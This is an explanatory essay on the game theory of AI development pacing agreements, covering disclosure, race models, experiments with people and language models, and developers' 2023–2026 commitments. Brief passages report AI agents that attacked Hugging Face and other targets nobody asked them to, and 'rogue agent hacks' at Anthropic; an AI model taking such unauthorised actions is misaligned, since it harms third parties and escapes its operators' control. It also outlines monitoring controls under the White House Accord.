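Suppose the strength of each developer's unreleased model is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each developer wants its partners in a pacing agreement to think its model is weak, so that they don't fear falling behind, and it can prove the model's true strength without spending or risking anything. If partners assume that a silent developer's model is at the average of 50, every developer below 50 gains by disclosing. The developers still silent are then between 50 and 100, with an average of 75, so those between 50 and 75 disclose too. The average for silent developers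 rises to 87.5, and the process continues until only a developer at 100 has no reason to disclose. Partners can therefore treat any silent developer as having the strongest possible model.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure has a downside for the developer or if partners cannot be sure that a silent developer has any proof to show. In the same example, suppose half of all developers have no usable test result and nobody can tell which half. Developers with proof then disclose only if their figure is below about 59. Those with stronger models stay silent, because partners cannot distinguish them from developers without a test.

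Weakness is also hard to prove. A developer can demonstrate a strong model by running it, but showing a weak model does not prove that the developer has no stronger one. Unravelling should therefore work better for developers that want to seem strong, perhaps to discourage a rival, than for those that want to reassure one.

The ability to prove something can even hurt the party that has it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties that would rather keep the other side uninformed, because a fully informed other side would take all the gains from a deal. In some equilibria, such a party ends up worse off than if it could prove nothing. If a developer adopts verifiable tests to reassure its partners, they may then expect it to use those tests every time.

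### Choosing a better moment to cheat

Parties can try to limit what they share, as some cartels did. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's analysis, sharing information helps a member cheat, but it also makes cheating easier to detect and lets members adjust the agreed prices to market conditions.

Shared information could also help a developer choose when to break a pacing agreement. Suppose a developer gains 5 by secretly speeding up if its rival's next model is weak and 1 if that model is strong, but later loses 4 when the rival retaliates. If the two cases are equally likely and the developer cannot tell them apart, it keeps the agreement, because its expected gain of 3 is less than the loss of 4. If the rivals share their test results, it waits until the rival's model is weak and then defects, because the gain is then 5.

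In some cartels, better information brings only the danger, so firms must be more patient to keep colluding. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof assumes that each firm can always detect a rival entering its home market and can price well there without knowing conditions elsewhere, so better information provides neither benefit. Developers that cannot detect each other's secret training runs do not meet the first assumption.

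When detection is imperfect, a middle level of information can be best for deterring cheating. In one example, better information helps a firm notice an intruder in its own market and predict when intruding on a rival's market will be profitable. A firm with no information about its rival's market risks little by intruding, because the rival notices only attempts that succeed. A firm with full information intrudes only when it is certain to succeed. Cheating is least attractive with partial information, because a firm may fail and still be caught.

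Some real cartels shared only totals. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so that each could work out its own market share but nobody else's. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) examines a bidding ring that hid the planned winning bid from its other members when it feared defection. A member that did not know the bid could not be sure of undercutting it. The paper's calibration suggests that randomizing the secret bid could raise the firms' profits by about 56 percent. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) finds that an intermediary that controls what firms learn and wants to protect collusion does best to hide differences among the highest states of the market.

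### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a remedy for cases where an inspection would expose the inspected party to attack. In their example, two countries dispute a territory, and country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover the army's weak point.

Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war 80 percent of the time, the territory is worth 1, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. War then gives country 2 an expected 0.7 and country 1 an expected 0.1, so both would prefer a split of 0.8 for country 2 and 0.2 for country 1. But if country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 fights. Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in the inspectors. If that exposed a weak point, though, and an attack there lowered its payoff by 0.3, the split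 would leave it with only 0.5, so it prefers war to inspection.

Their solution lets each party delegate its decision to a commitment device, such as a computer program that the other party's program can examine. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device rules out an attack and accepts the split. Country 2 then gets 0.8 and country 1 gets 0.2, and both do better than they would in a war.

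With more than two parties, if every device matches the agreed design, the devices share their secrets and follow the joint plan. If one party submits a different device, the others share only among themselves and use what they know to punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every party at least what it would get under this punishment. The theorem, unlike the truth-telling rules for defecting groups, does not require parties to prefer honest reports, because a party can withhold its type but cannot fake it.

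The theorem describes an upper limit on cooperation, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the abilities needed to reach it. A company's managers cannot let a rival inspect their future decisions, and a developer that has learned a rival's training method cannot prove that it will never use that method.

| Kind of information | Who receives it | Effect on an agreement | Assumption behind the effect |
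|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, in a decisive race | All rivals | Weakens it when rivals are close, helps when they are far apart | A small lead nearly always wins |
| Capabilities, when luck matters | All rivals | Usually strengthens it | Cutting safety gains a close rival little |
| A discovered danger | The public, including rivals | Speeds repairs but may also speed up a rival | Danger is a sign of progress, and the rival can still catch up |
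| A discovered danger | Only those who can repair it | Speeds repairs without provoking a rival | The channel does not leak |
| Proof of a weak model | Partners in the agreement | Reassures them and makes silence suspicious | Proof is cheap, and everyone is known to have it |
| A rival's temporary weakness | A party tempted to defect | Weakens it | Detection does not depend on this information |
| Any private fact that can be proved | Only parties bound not to misuse it | Strengthens it | Commitments are visible and cannot be broken |

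## When a shared danger makes rivals hold back

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, yet the teams still skimp on safety. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the others. A shared danger can have more effect on firms that watch each other and adjust their speed as they go, because one firm's restraint may then lead its rival to hold back too.

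### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research and public institutions can cope with AI up to a capability called the safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do.

There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

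exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂),

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two firms' capabilities and α is greater than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but equal progress by both raises both profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour.

- In the racing profile, both firms always choose speed 1.
- In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind always races, while the leader may race for a time and then wait for its rival or the threshold to catch up.

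Neither profile punishes past conduct. Each firm looks only at the current capabilities and the threshold.

### Three levels of risk

Suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. Racing makes a firm's own profit grow by 40 percent a year and reduces its rival's by 20 percent a year. Both firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold.

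Profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race, and by 10 percent if both pace, which also removes the danger. Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's growth by 10 percentage points, while slowing down alone lowers a firm's growth by 20, because its rival does not slow down in return. These two numbers, in general (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, separate the three regions. The table gives the value of each course of action in multiples of a firm's current annual profit, for firms that start level at the threshold.

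| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Profiles in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing only |

At 5 percent, the firms are in deadlock. Each can get a payoff of at least 6.7 by racing, whatever the other does, so no threat could make it pace forever for a payoff of 5.

At 15 percent, both firms prefer pacing, but each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Pacing is worthwhile when speeding up would soon lead the rival to race. But if the rival will race anyway, a firm level with it cannot reduce the danger by stopping, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. A leader can reduce it, but only until its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down in this way gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with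 0.3448 from racing at once.

At 25 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Adding threats does not extend the range in which firms can pace forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger sustains pacing only if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing, which is the same lower limit that applies without threats. Threats can also support forms of cooperation that are riskier than pacing. If a racing firm's profit grows fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the risk, the two firms can earn more by taking turns racing past the threshold than by pacing.

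The firms also have to slow down early enough. Pausing does not remove the danger from systems that already exist, so a long wait for safety to catch up is risky as well as expensive. At a risk of 15 percent, evenly matched firms in the example will pause only if the threshold will reach them within about a year, and one year of joint racing puts them too far ahead for that. At 25 percent, they will accept a wait of up to about two years.

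### When rivals see a model only on release

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's speed immediately. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. This delay creates the same problem as the response window between states, except that the defector gains extra profit from its lead instead of a decisive victory.

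Below the lower limit, pacing fails at any delay, as before. In the middle region, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest delay pacing can survive is as follows:

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay before release |
|---|---|
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the danger is 20 percent or more, a firm has no incentive to pass the threshold even if nobody would notice for years, as long as it expects its rival to keep pacing. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium, however long detection takes, under the ordinary Nash test that Fudenberg and Koh use in this extension.

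Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers no one until it is released. A developer that used such a model to automate its own research would both benefit from a breach and face the danger sooner, so the true limits could be longer or shorter. They suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay.

### When the shared loss cancels out

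Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about high risk. In its model, two players compete to deploy AGI first, and a catastrophe would harm both, but the risk drops out of the comparison that determines when they deploy.

Suppose the first to deploy gets 10 and the other gets 2. Whoever deploys, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 50. Going first is then worth 5 on average, and going second is worth −3. If each player would lose 200 instead, the values are −10 and −18. Going first is better by 8 in both cases, so a player that is sure its rival will deploy tries to deploy first, even when both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the losses from a catastrophe grow.

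The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the idea to the United States and China, arguing that both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Both positions could be right about the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. The disagreement would then be about what each state expects from the other, and whether each could detect the other changing course in time to respond.

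In other models, a race can change how fast safety advances. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Firms may also hold back for reasons unrelated to a shared disaster. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experiments. But a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar.

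### Committing voluntarily, with a penalty for cheating

If the danger falls mainly on whoever takes the risk, developers can agree to penalties instead of relying on shared fear. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. Safe development costs a little each round and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development avoids that cost and is faster, at speed *s*, but the developer that chooses it loses all its gains with probability *p*.

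When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safety is risk-dominant only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, both developers do better by taking the risk when *p* is below 33 percent, and safety spreads without help when *p* is above 78 percent. Between these limits, they would do better if both were safe, but unsafe development spreads.

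"Spreads" here means spreads by imitation, because the model's 100 developers tend to copy whoever earns more rather than calculate their best strategy.

Punishing all unsafe development can help in the middle range. But if punishment is cheap and effective, it also suppresses risks below 33 percent that would have benefited both developers, and a regulator may not know how great the risk is. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair decide beforehand whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both accept, and a developer that refuses may take risks without penalty. A developer that commits and then cheats is slowed down in one of two ways:

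- Under peer punishment, its partner imposes the penalty and loses some speed too.
- Under institutional punishment, an outside body such as the European Union imposes it.

With peer punishment, developers that openly refuse to commit dominate at low risk. In the lower part of the middle range, the dominant developers commit, comply and punish cheats. At higher risks, most developers act safely without a commitment. In the middle range, developers willing to commit also race when their partner refuses, so refusing does not let a developer exploit them. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers make false commitments. Institutional punishment gives similar results, though a weaker penalty leads to less safety in the middle range.

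The scheme depends on a partner noticing a breach after each round and being able to slow the cheat down. AI companies have no obvious way to slow a rival down, although Han and colleagues suggest that a legal contract or damage to the cheat's reputation could serve instead. They also judge which risks are worth taking by the developers' payoffs alone, which leaves out harm to the public. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the underlying race model, reports that its results also hold when setbacks are collective.

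### People in a race with private risk

The earlier race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han resembles this model, but people played it in pairs. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. In each round, each player earned 1 if both chose to be safe and 2 if both chose to be unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had advanced further won 100, or each won 50 if they tied. Any player who won a prize then lost everything with a probability equal to the maximum risk *p* multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe.

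Two players who are always safe expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect (1 − *p*)(50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − *p*) × 68 each, so both do better under joint safety if *p* is above about 0.13. But an unsafe player facing a safe one expects (1 − *p*) × 121.6, so safety is the best reply to safety only if *p* is at least 0.515. The choice between the two strategies is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between about 0.13 and 0.515, and a stag hunt when *p* is between 0.515 and about 0.92.

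| | *p* = 10% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Unsafe choices by participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Even at 90 percent, participants made unsafe choices more than half the time, although they would have earned almost nine times as much if they had all chosen safety as if they had all raced. The researchers had planned to compare only 60 and 90 percent. They later added a 10 percent version, which produced significantly more unsafe choices than either of the others.

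Part of the explanation may be that players could mix safe and unsafe actions. A player who is unsafe once and then copies an always-safe opponent wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with *p* at 90 percent, that one unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent risk and yields about 99 on average instead of 59. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can respond to each other. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies the researchers compared is to start safe and then copy the opponent.

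Whether players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option depended on the previous round. After a round in which both players were safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in the fullest model. If a player had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to be unsafe again. This suggests that a party that has been complying with an agreement may stop when it falls behind.

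The experiment does not test the effect of a shared disaster, because the risk is private and a player who loses the race does not face it. If one draw decided the fate of both players, a player facing an unsafe opponent would expect (1 − *p*) × 5.4 from being safe and (1 − *p*) × 68 from being unsafe. The risk would cancel out of the comparison, as in Tan's model, and two unsafe players would have no reason to switch to being safe, however high *p* was. With private risk, that equilibrium disappears when *p* is above 0.92.

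### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the experiment with language models in place of people. In the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average at 54 percent, but it responded much less to its opponent's previous move than people did. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found that people used all eleven, while most of the models used only a few.

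They also extended the race to as many as five companies. One can calculate from their payoff formula how the two limits on *p* change with the number of companies. The table also gives the share of unsafe choices by the two models in the main set of larger races.

| Companies | Joint safety pays above | Safety is the best reply to safety above | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 51% | | |
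| 3 | 20% | 69% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 26% | 78% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 33% | 83% | 22% | 84% |

Both limits rise with the number of companies. When everyone is safe, more companies share the prize, but a lone unsafe company still wins all of it. The models did not follow this pattern, since their unsafe choices peaked at four companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when leading and 33 percent when last, whereas position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano.

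These results are weak evidence about how companies would behave. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the models compared with people, it recalled the game's rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the instructions described a company's executive. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

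### Wrong, divided or insulated firms

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how great the danger is, agree about it, and lose all future profit in a disaster. The earlier example, in which pacing requires a yearly risk of at least 10 percent, shows what happens when each assumption is dropped.

Suppose the true risk is 15 percent but both firms believe it is 8 percent. They think a joint race is worth 5.6, so they race and get 4 instead of the 5 they would have had by pacing. The opposite mistake reduces profit but not safety. Firms that believe the risk is 15 percent when it is really 5 percent pace and get 5, when racing would have given them 6.7. Firms may also be wrong about where the threshold is. If they have unknowingly gone more than half a unit of capability past it, pausing is no longer worth the wait by the time they find out.

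If only firm B believes the risk is 8 percent, B races. Firm A, which correctly believes the risk is 15 percent, cannot reduce the danger by holding back while B is level with it, so A races too. The less worried firm's choice therefore determines what both firms do. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) finds a similar effect in a model where safety restrictions make a technology less powerful. In any equilibrium where players do not randomize, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if they weigh victory against catastrophe differently.

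Developer A may not know what B believes, and this uncertainty does A much more harm when B's progress is secret. If speeds are visible, A can pace and watch what B does, losing almost nothing. If B's progress stays hidden for a year, pacing leaves A half a unit of capability behind where it would have been by racing, and its profit is about 18 percent lower from then on.

Suppose that only half of disasters would end the firms' profits, while the rest would harm only the public. At a true risk of 15 percent, the risk to the firms' profits is 7.5 percent, so they race. Pacing would become worthwhile for them only if at least two thirds of disasters would end their profits. Legal liability could make firms bear enough of the losses to change their choice, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if firms take losses to society into account. But when the risk is 5 percent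 a year, even firms that would lose all their profits in any disaster prefer to race. The public might find that risk far too high, but the firms would have no reason to make a pacing agreement, so only outside pressure could slow them.

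## What AI developers have promised, and when they may withdraw

The models so far assume that every party knows what an agreement requires of it, but the promises AI developers have made are often less definite. To analyse a promise as a game, we need to know which companies it binds, what counts as a breach, what follows a breach, and when a company may leave. The promises developers had made by December 2026 name the companies but leave much of the rest unspecified.

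### From joint pledges to company rules

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight pledges, which appear in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed, for example, to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do. They also agreed to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

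None of the pledges limits the speed of development. Most set no amount or standard, so a company that promised to invest in security could keep its word by spending very little. The text contains no penalty for a breach and no procedure for leaving. Rivals could see whether a company had published a report but not how thoroughly it had tested a system, so they had little to respond to. The main pressure came from the government, which said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and would pursue legislation.

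At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the limits in those frameworks. Each company set its own limits, so each largely decided what would count as a breach.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's framework includes an exit that depends on what its rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to

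- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

A promise to hold back would be hard to keep without such an exit, though critics objected to the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In the running example, a developer that held back whatever its rival did would get 0 in every period against a rival that raced, and the rival would get 5. If the developer can stop holding back, both get 1 in each period after the first. The clause therefore limits a developer's loss when its rival races first, and it could also deter the rival from racing, much as the grim trigger does.

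The clause is a weaker deterrent than the grim trigger because OpenAI only "may" respond. Suppose the rival thinks OpenAI will respond with probability *r* and will otherwise hold back forever. Racing then gives the rival an average payoff of 5 − 4δ*r*, so it keeps to the agreement only if δ*r* is at least 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, *r* must be at least 56 percent. The clause also applies only once a rival releases a system, so training a dangerous model in secret would not trigger it.

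The clause can also spread one company's carelessness to others. "Another frontier AI developer" could be a newcomer that has promised nothing and gains little from anyone's restraint, so the threat of a response would not deter it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, every established developer's safeguards rate 100, and a newcomer releases a dangerous system with safeguards rated 40. If all the established developers had clauses like OpenAI's, and "more protective" means more protective than the newcomer, they could all drop to just above 40.

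That floor depends on accurate judgement. Suppose two developers each underestimate the other's safeguards by 20 percent, and each then sets its own 10 percent above its estimate. Their safeguards fall by 12 percent each round, from 100 to 53 after five rounds, although neither developer was careless to begin with. The requirement to confirm that the risks have changed guards against this spiral, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards makes that judgement itself.

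The test of overall risk has a similar gap. If the newcomer's release brings the chance of severe harm to 10 percent, and each established developer that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point, each may decide that the increase it causes is not meaningful. If four of them relax their safeguards, the chance rises to 14 percent.

A company can also leave by rewriting its framework. In August 2026, after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement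 learning, a form of training by trial and error. Both changes make the rules stricter, but a company that can tighten its rules without its rivals' consent can loosen them that way too. Expensive safeguards also give rivals more to gain by skipping them.

### What the 2026 proposals would add

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that designs its own successor without human help. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the essay raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified slowdown. OpenAI's clause permits less caution if one rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's idea calls for more restraint if others verifiably show it too. A company risks little by making such an offer, but if every company waits for proof of the others' restraint, none has to begin.

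Amodei made a more detailed proposal in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He also cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
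2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators could help with the verification the other two steps need, but they would not slow anything down by themselves. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

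The other leaders responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. These statements may have raised each company's estimate of how likely the others were to cooperate, but they did not bind anyone to a particular speed. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. Without a definition, companies cannot tell a breach from a difference of interpretation.

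Pachocki's proposal of November 22 comes closest to supplying one. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes it at length. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, which would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. The limit would stay in place until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, after which developers would move on to the next limit. This design has an advantage over an agreement with a fixed end date, because a developer that breaks one limit still has to deal with its rivals over the next.

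A more serious weakness is that developers would build up unused progress while the limit was in force. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers would still have an incentive to discover better methods, even if they could not yet use them in a large training run. A developer that broke the limit could then very quickly reach the point it would have reached without one.

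In the running example, this makes the gain from a sprint grow over time, say by half the usual gain for each quarter under the limit. At a discount factor of 0.8, later losses can deter a sprint worth up to four times the usual gain, so the agreement holds for six quarters and fails in the seventh. Developers that foresee the failure have reason to defect earlier, as they would before a known end date. But their rivals have also stored progress and could respond just as fast once they noticed the breach.

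Larsen and colleagues still think the limits would help, and they note that almost every way of slowing AI lets some kind of potential progress accumulate. They would prefer to restrict the discovery of new training methods as well. They also warn that today's base models may already be capable enough that later stages of training could turn them into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case developers could race without crossing the limit. Pachocki does not specify in the post who would judge whether a developer has crossed it.

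Amodei moved towards legislation in the same month, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators within companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pacing of the frontier. A law could bind companies that would never sign a voluntary pact, and a court could enforce it. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but outsiders cannot observe what Anthropic believes, so they could not tell whether it had broken the promise.

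OpenAI also wanted rules that applied to more than one company. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described pacing as a combination of collective action by developers and government measures that change developers' incentives. On November 30, its *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

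### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Four of them had made the White House pledges in July 2023, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to the others, had joined those pledges that September. The Accord sets no limit on speed. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

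1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

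A company without an outside auditor would clearly be in breach, but whether a company's controls were good enough would be a matter of opinion, and the evidence would go to that company's own board. The other companies could not respond to a breach they never heard about, so a trigger strategy would be of little use. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings could help if the companies compared audit results there, but the Accord does not require that.

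The Accord came with no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Because the Accord creates no legal duty, a company can stop complying whenever it is willing to accept the damage to its reputation.

The Accord mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law, and that prospect could deter a breach. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector is deterred only if it expects to lose more than 2. If a law would lower its payoff by 8, a breach would have to raise the chance of that law by more than 25 percentage points. The threat is weak in both respects. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, and a law cannot deter a company that wants one. Amodei told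 reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, in Basu's words, treated it as mission accomplished (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

The courts may provide a penalty that the Accord lacks. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. But a lawsuit comes after some harm has occurred, so it does little to deter a company from merely training faster than it promised.

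| Promise or proposal | Whom it binds | What counts as a breach | How a company can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Seven companies at first, others later | Unclear for most of the eight pledges | Stop complying |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | OpenAI | Relaxing safeguards without meeting the four conditions | Show that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, or rewrite the framework |
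| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies | Lacking any of the four layers of control | Stop complying |
| Pachocki's common limits, 2026 | Developers that adopt them | Crossing a limit before the milestone | Reach the milestone, then face the next limit |

### When one company pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026 without any agreement. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

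These pauses refute the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. They are weaker evidence about whether a company would keep a pacing agreement, because each followed a failure of the company's own systems, and continuing would have exposed it to further accidents, lawsuits and embarrassment. A developer in that position might pause even if it expected its rivals to race.

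A short pause also loses a firm little profit. In the earlier numerical example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing raises a firm's own profit by 40 percent a year. A firm that stopped completely for two weeks while its rival raced would have about 1.5 percent less profit from then on, compared with 33 percent less if it stopped for a year. During a pause, a company can keep selling the models it has already built. OpenAI presented a range of new products on September 29, while its second pause was still in force.

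In public, rivals mostly matched each other's caution. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to show which was more attuned to safety, without slowing so much that they lost customers. Altman also promised to copy Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Both companies had endorsed it within hours of its publication, which is better evidence against deadlock than their employees' signatures alone. But each company was also dealing with its own incidents, so the pauses do not show that either would have slowed down because the other did.

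Outsiders also could not see whether anyone sped up in the meantime. Anthropic's rivals learned of its pause only afterwards, too late to pause in return. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". If a company announced a pause in advance and let its rivals verify it, they could match it, but they would also know when they could gain the most by racing.

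### "They could simply stop"

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observes that if company leaders really think AI is moving too fast, they could in theory slow their own work at any time, without asking anyone. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, it would show that their proposals were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Altman partly accepted the point, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

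The usual reply, made in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), is that a company that paused while the rest continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. The paper also cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. Such long commitments make even a joint slowdown expensive, because the company must pay whether or not it uses the computers to race.

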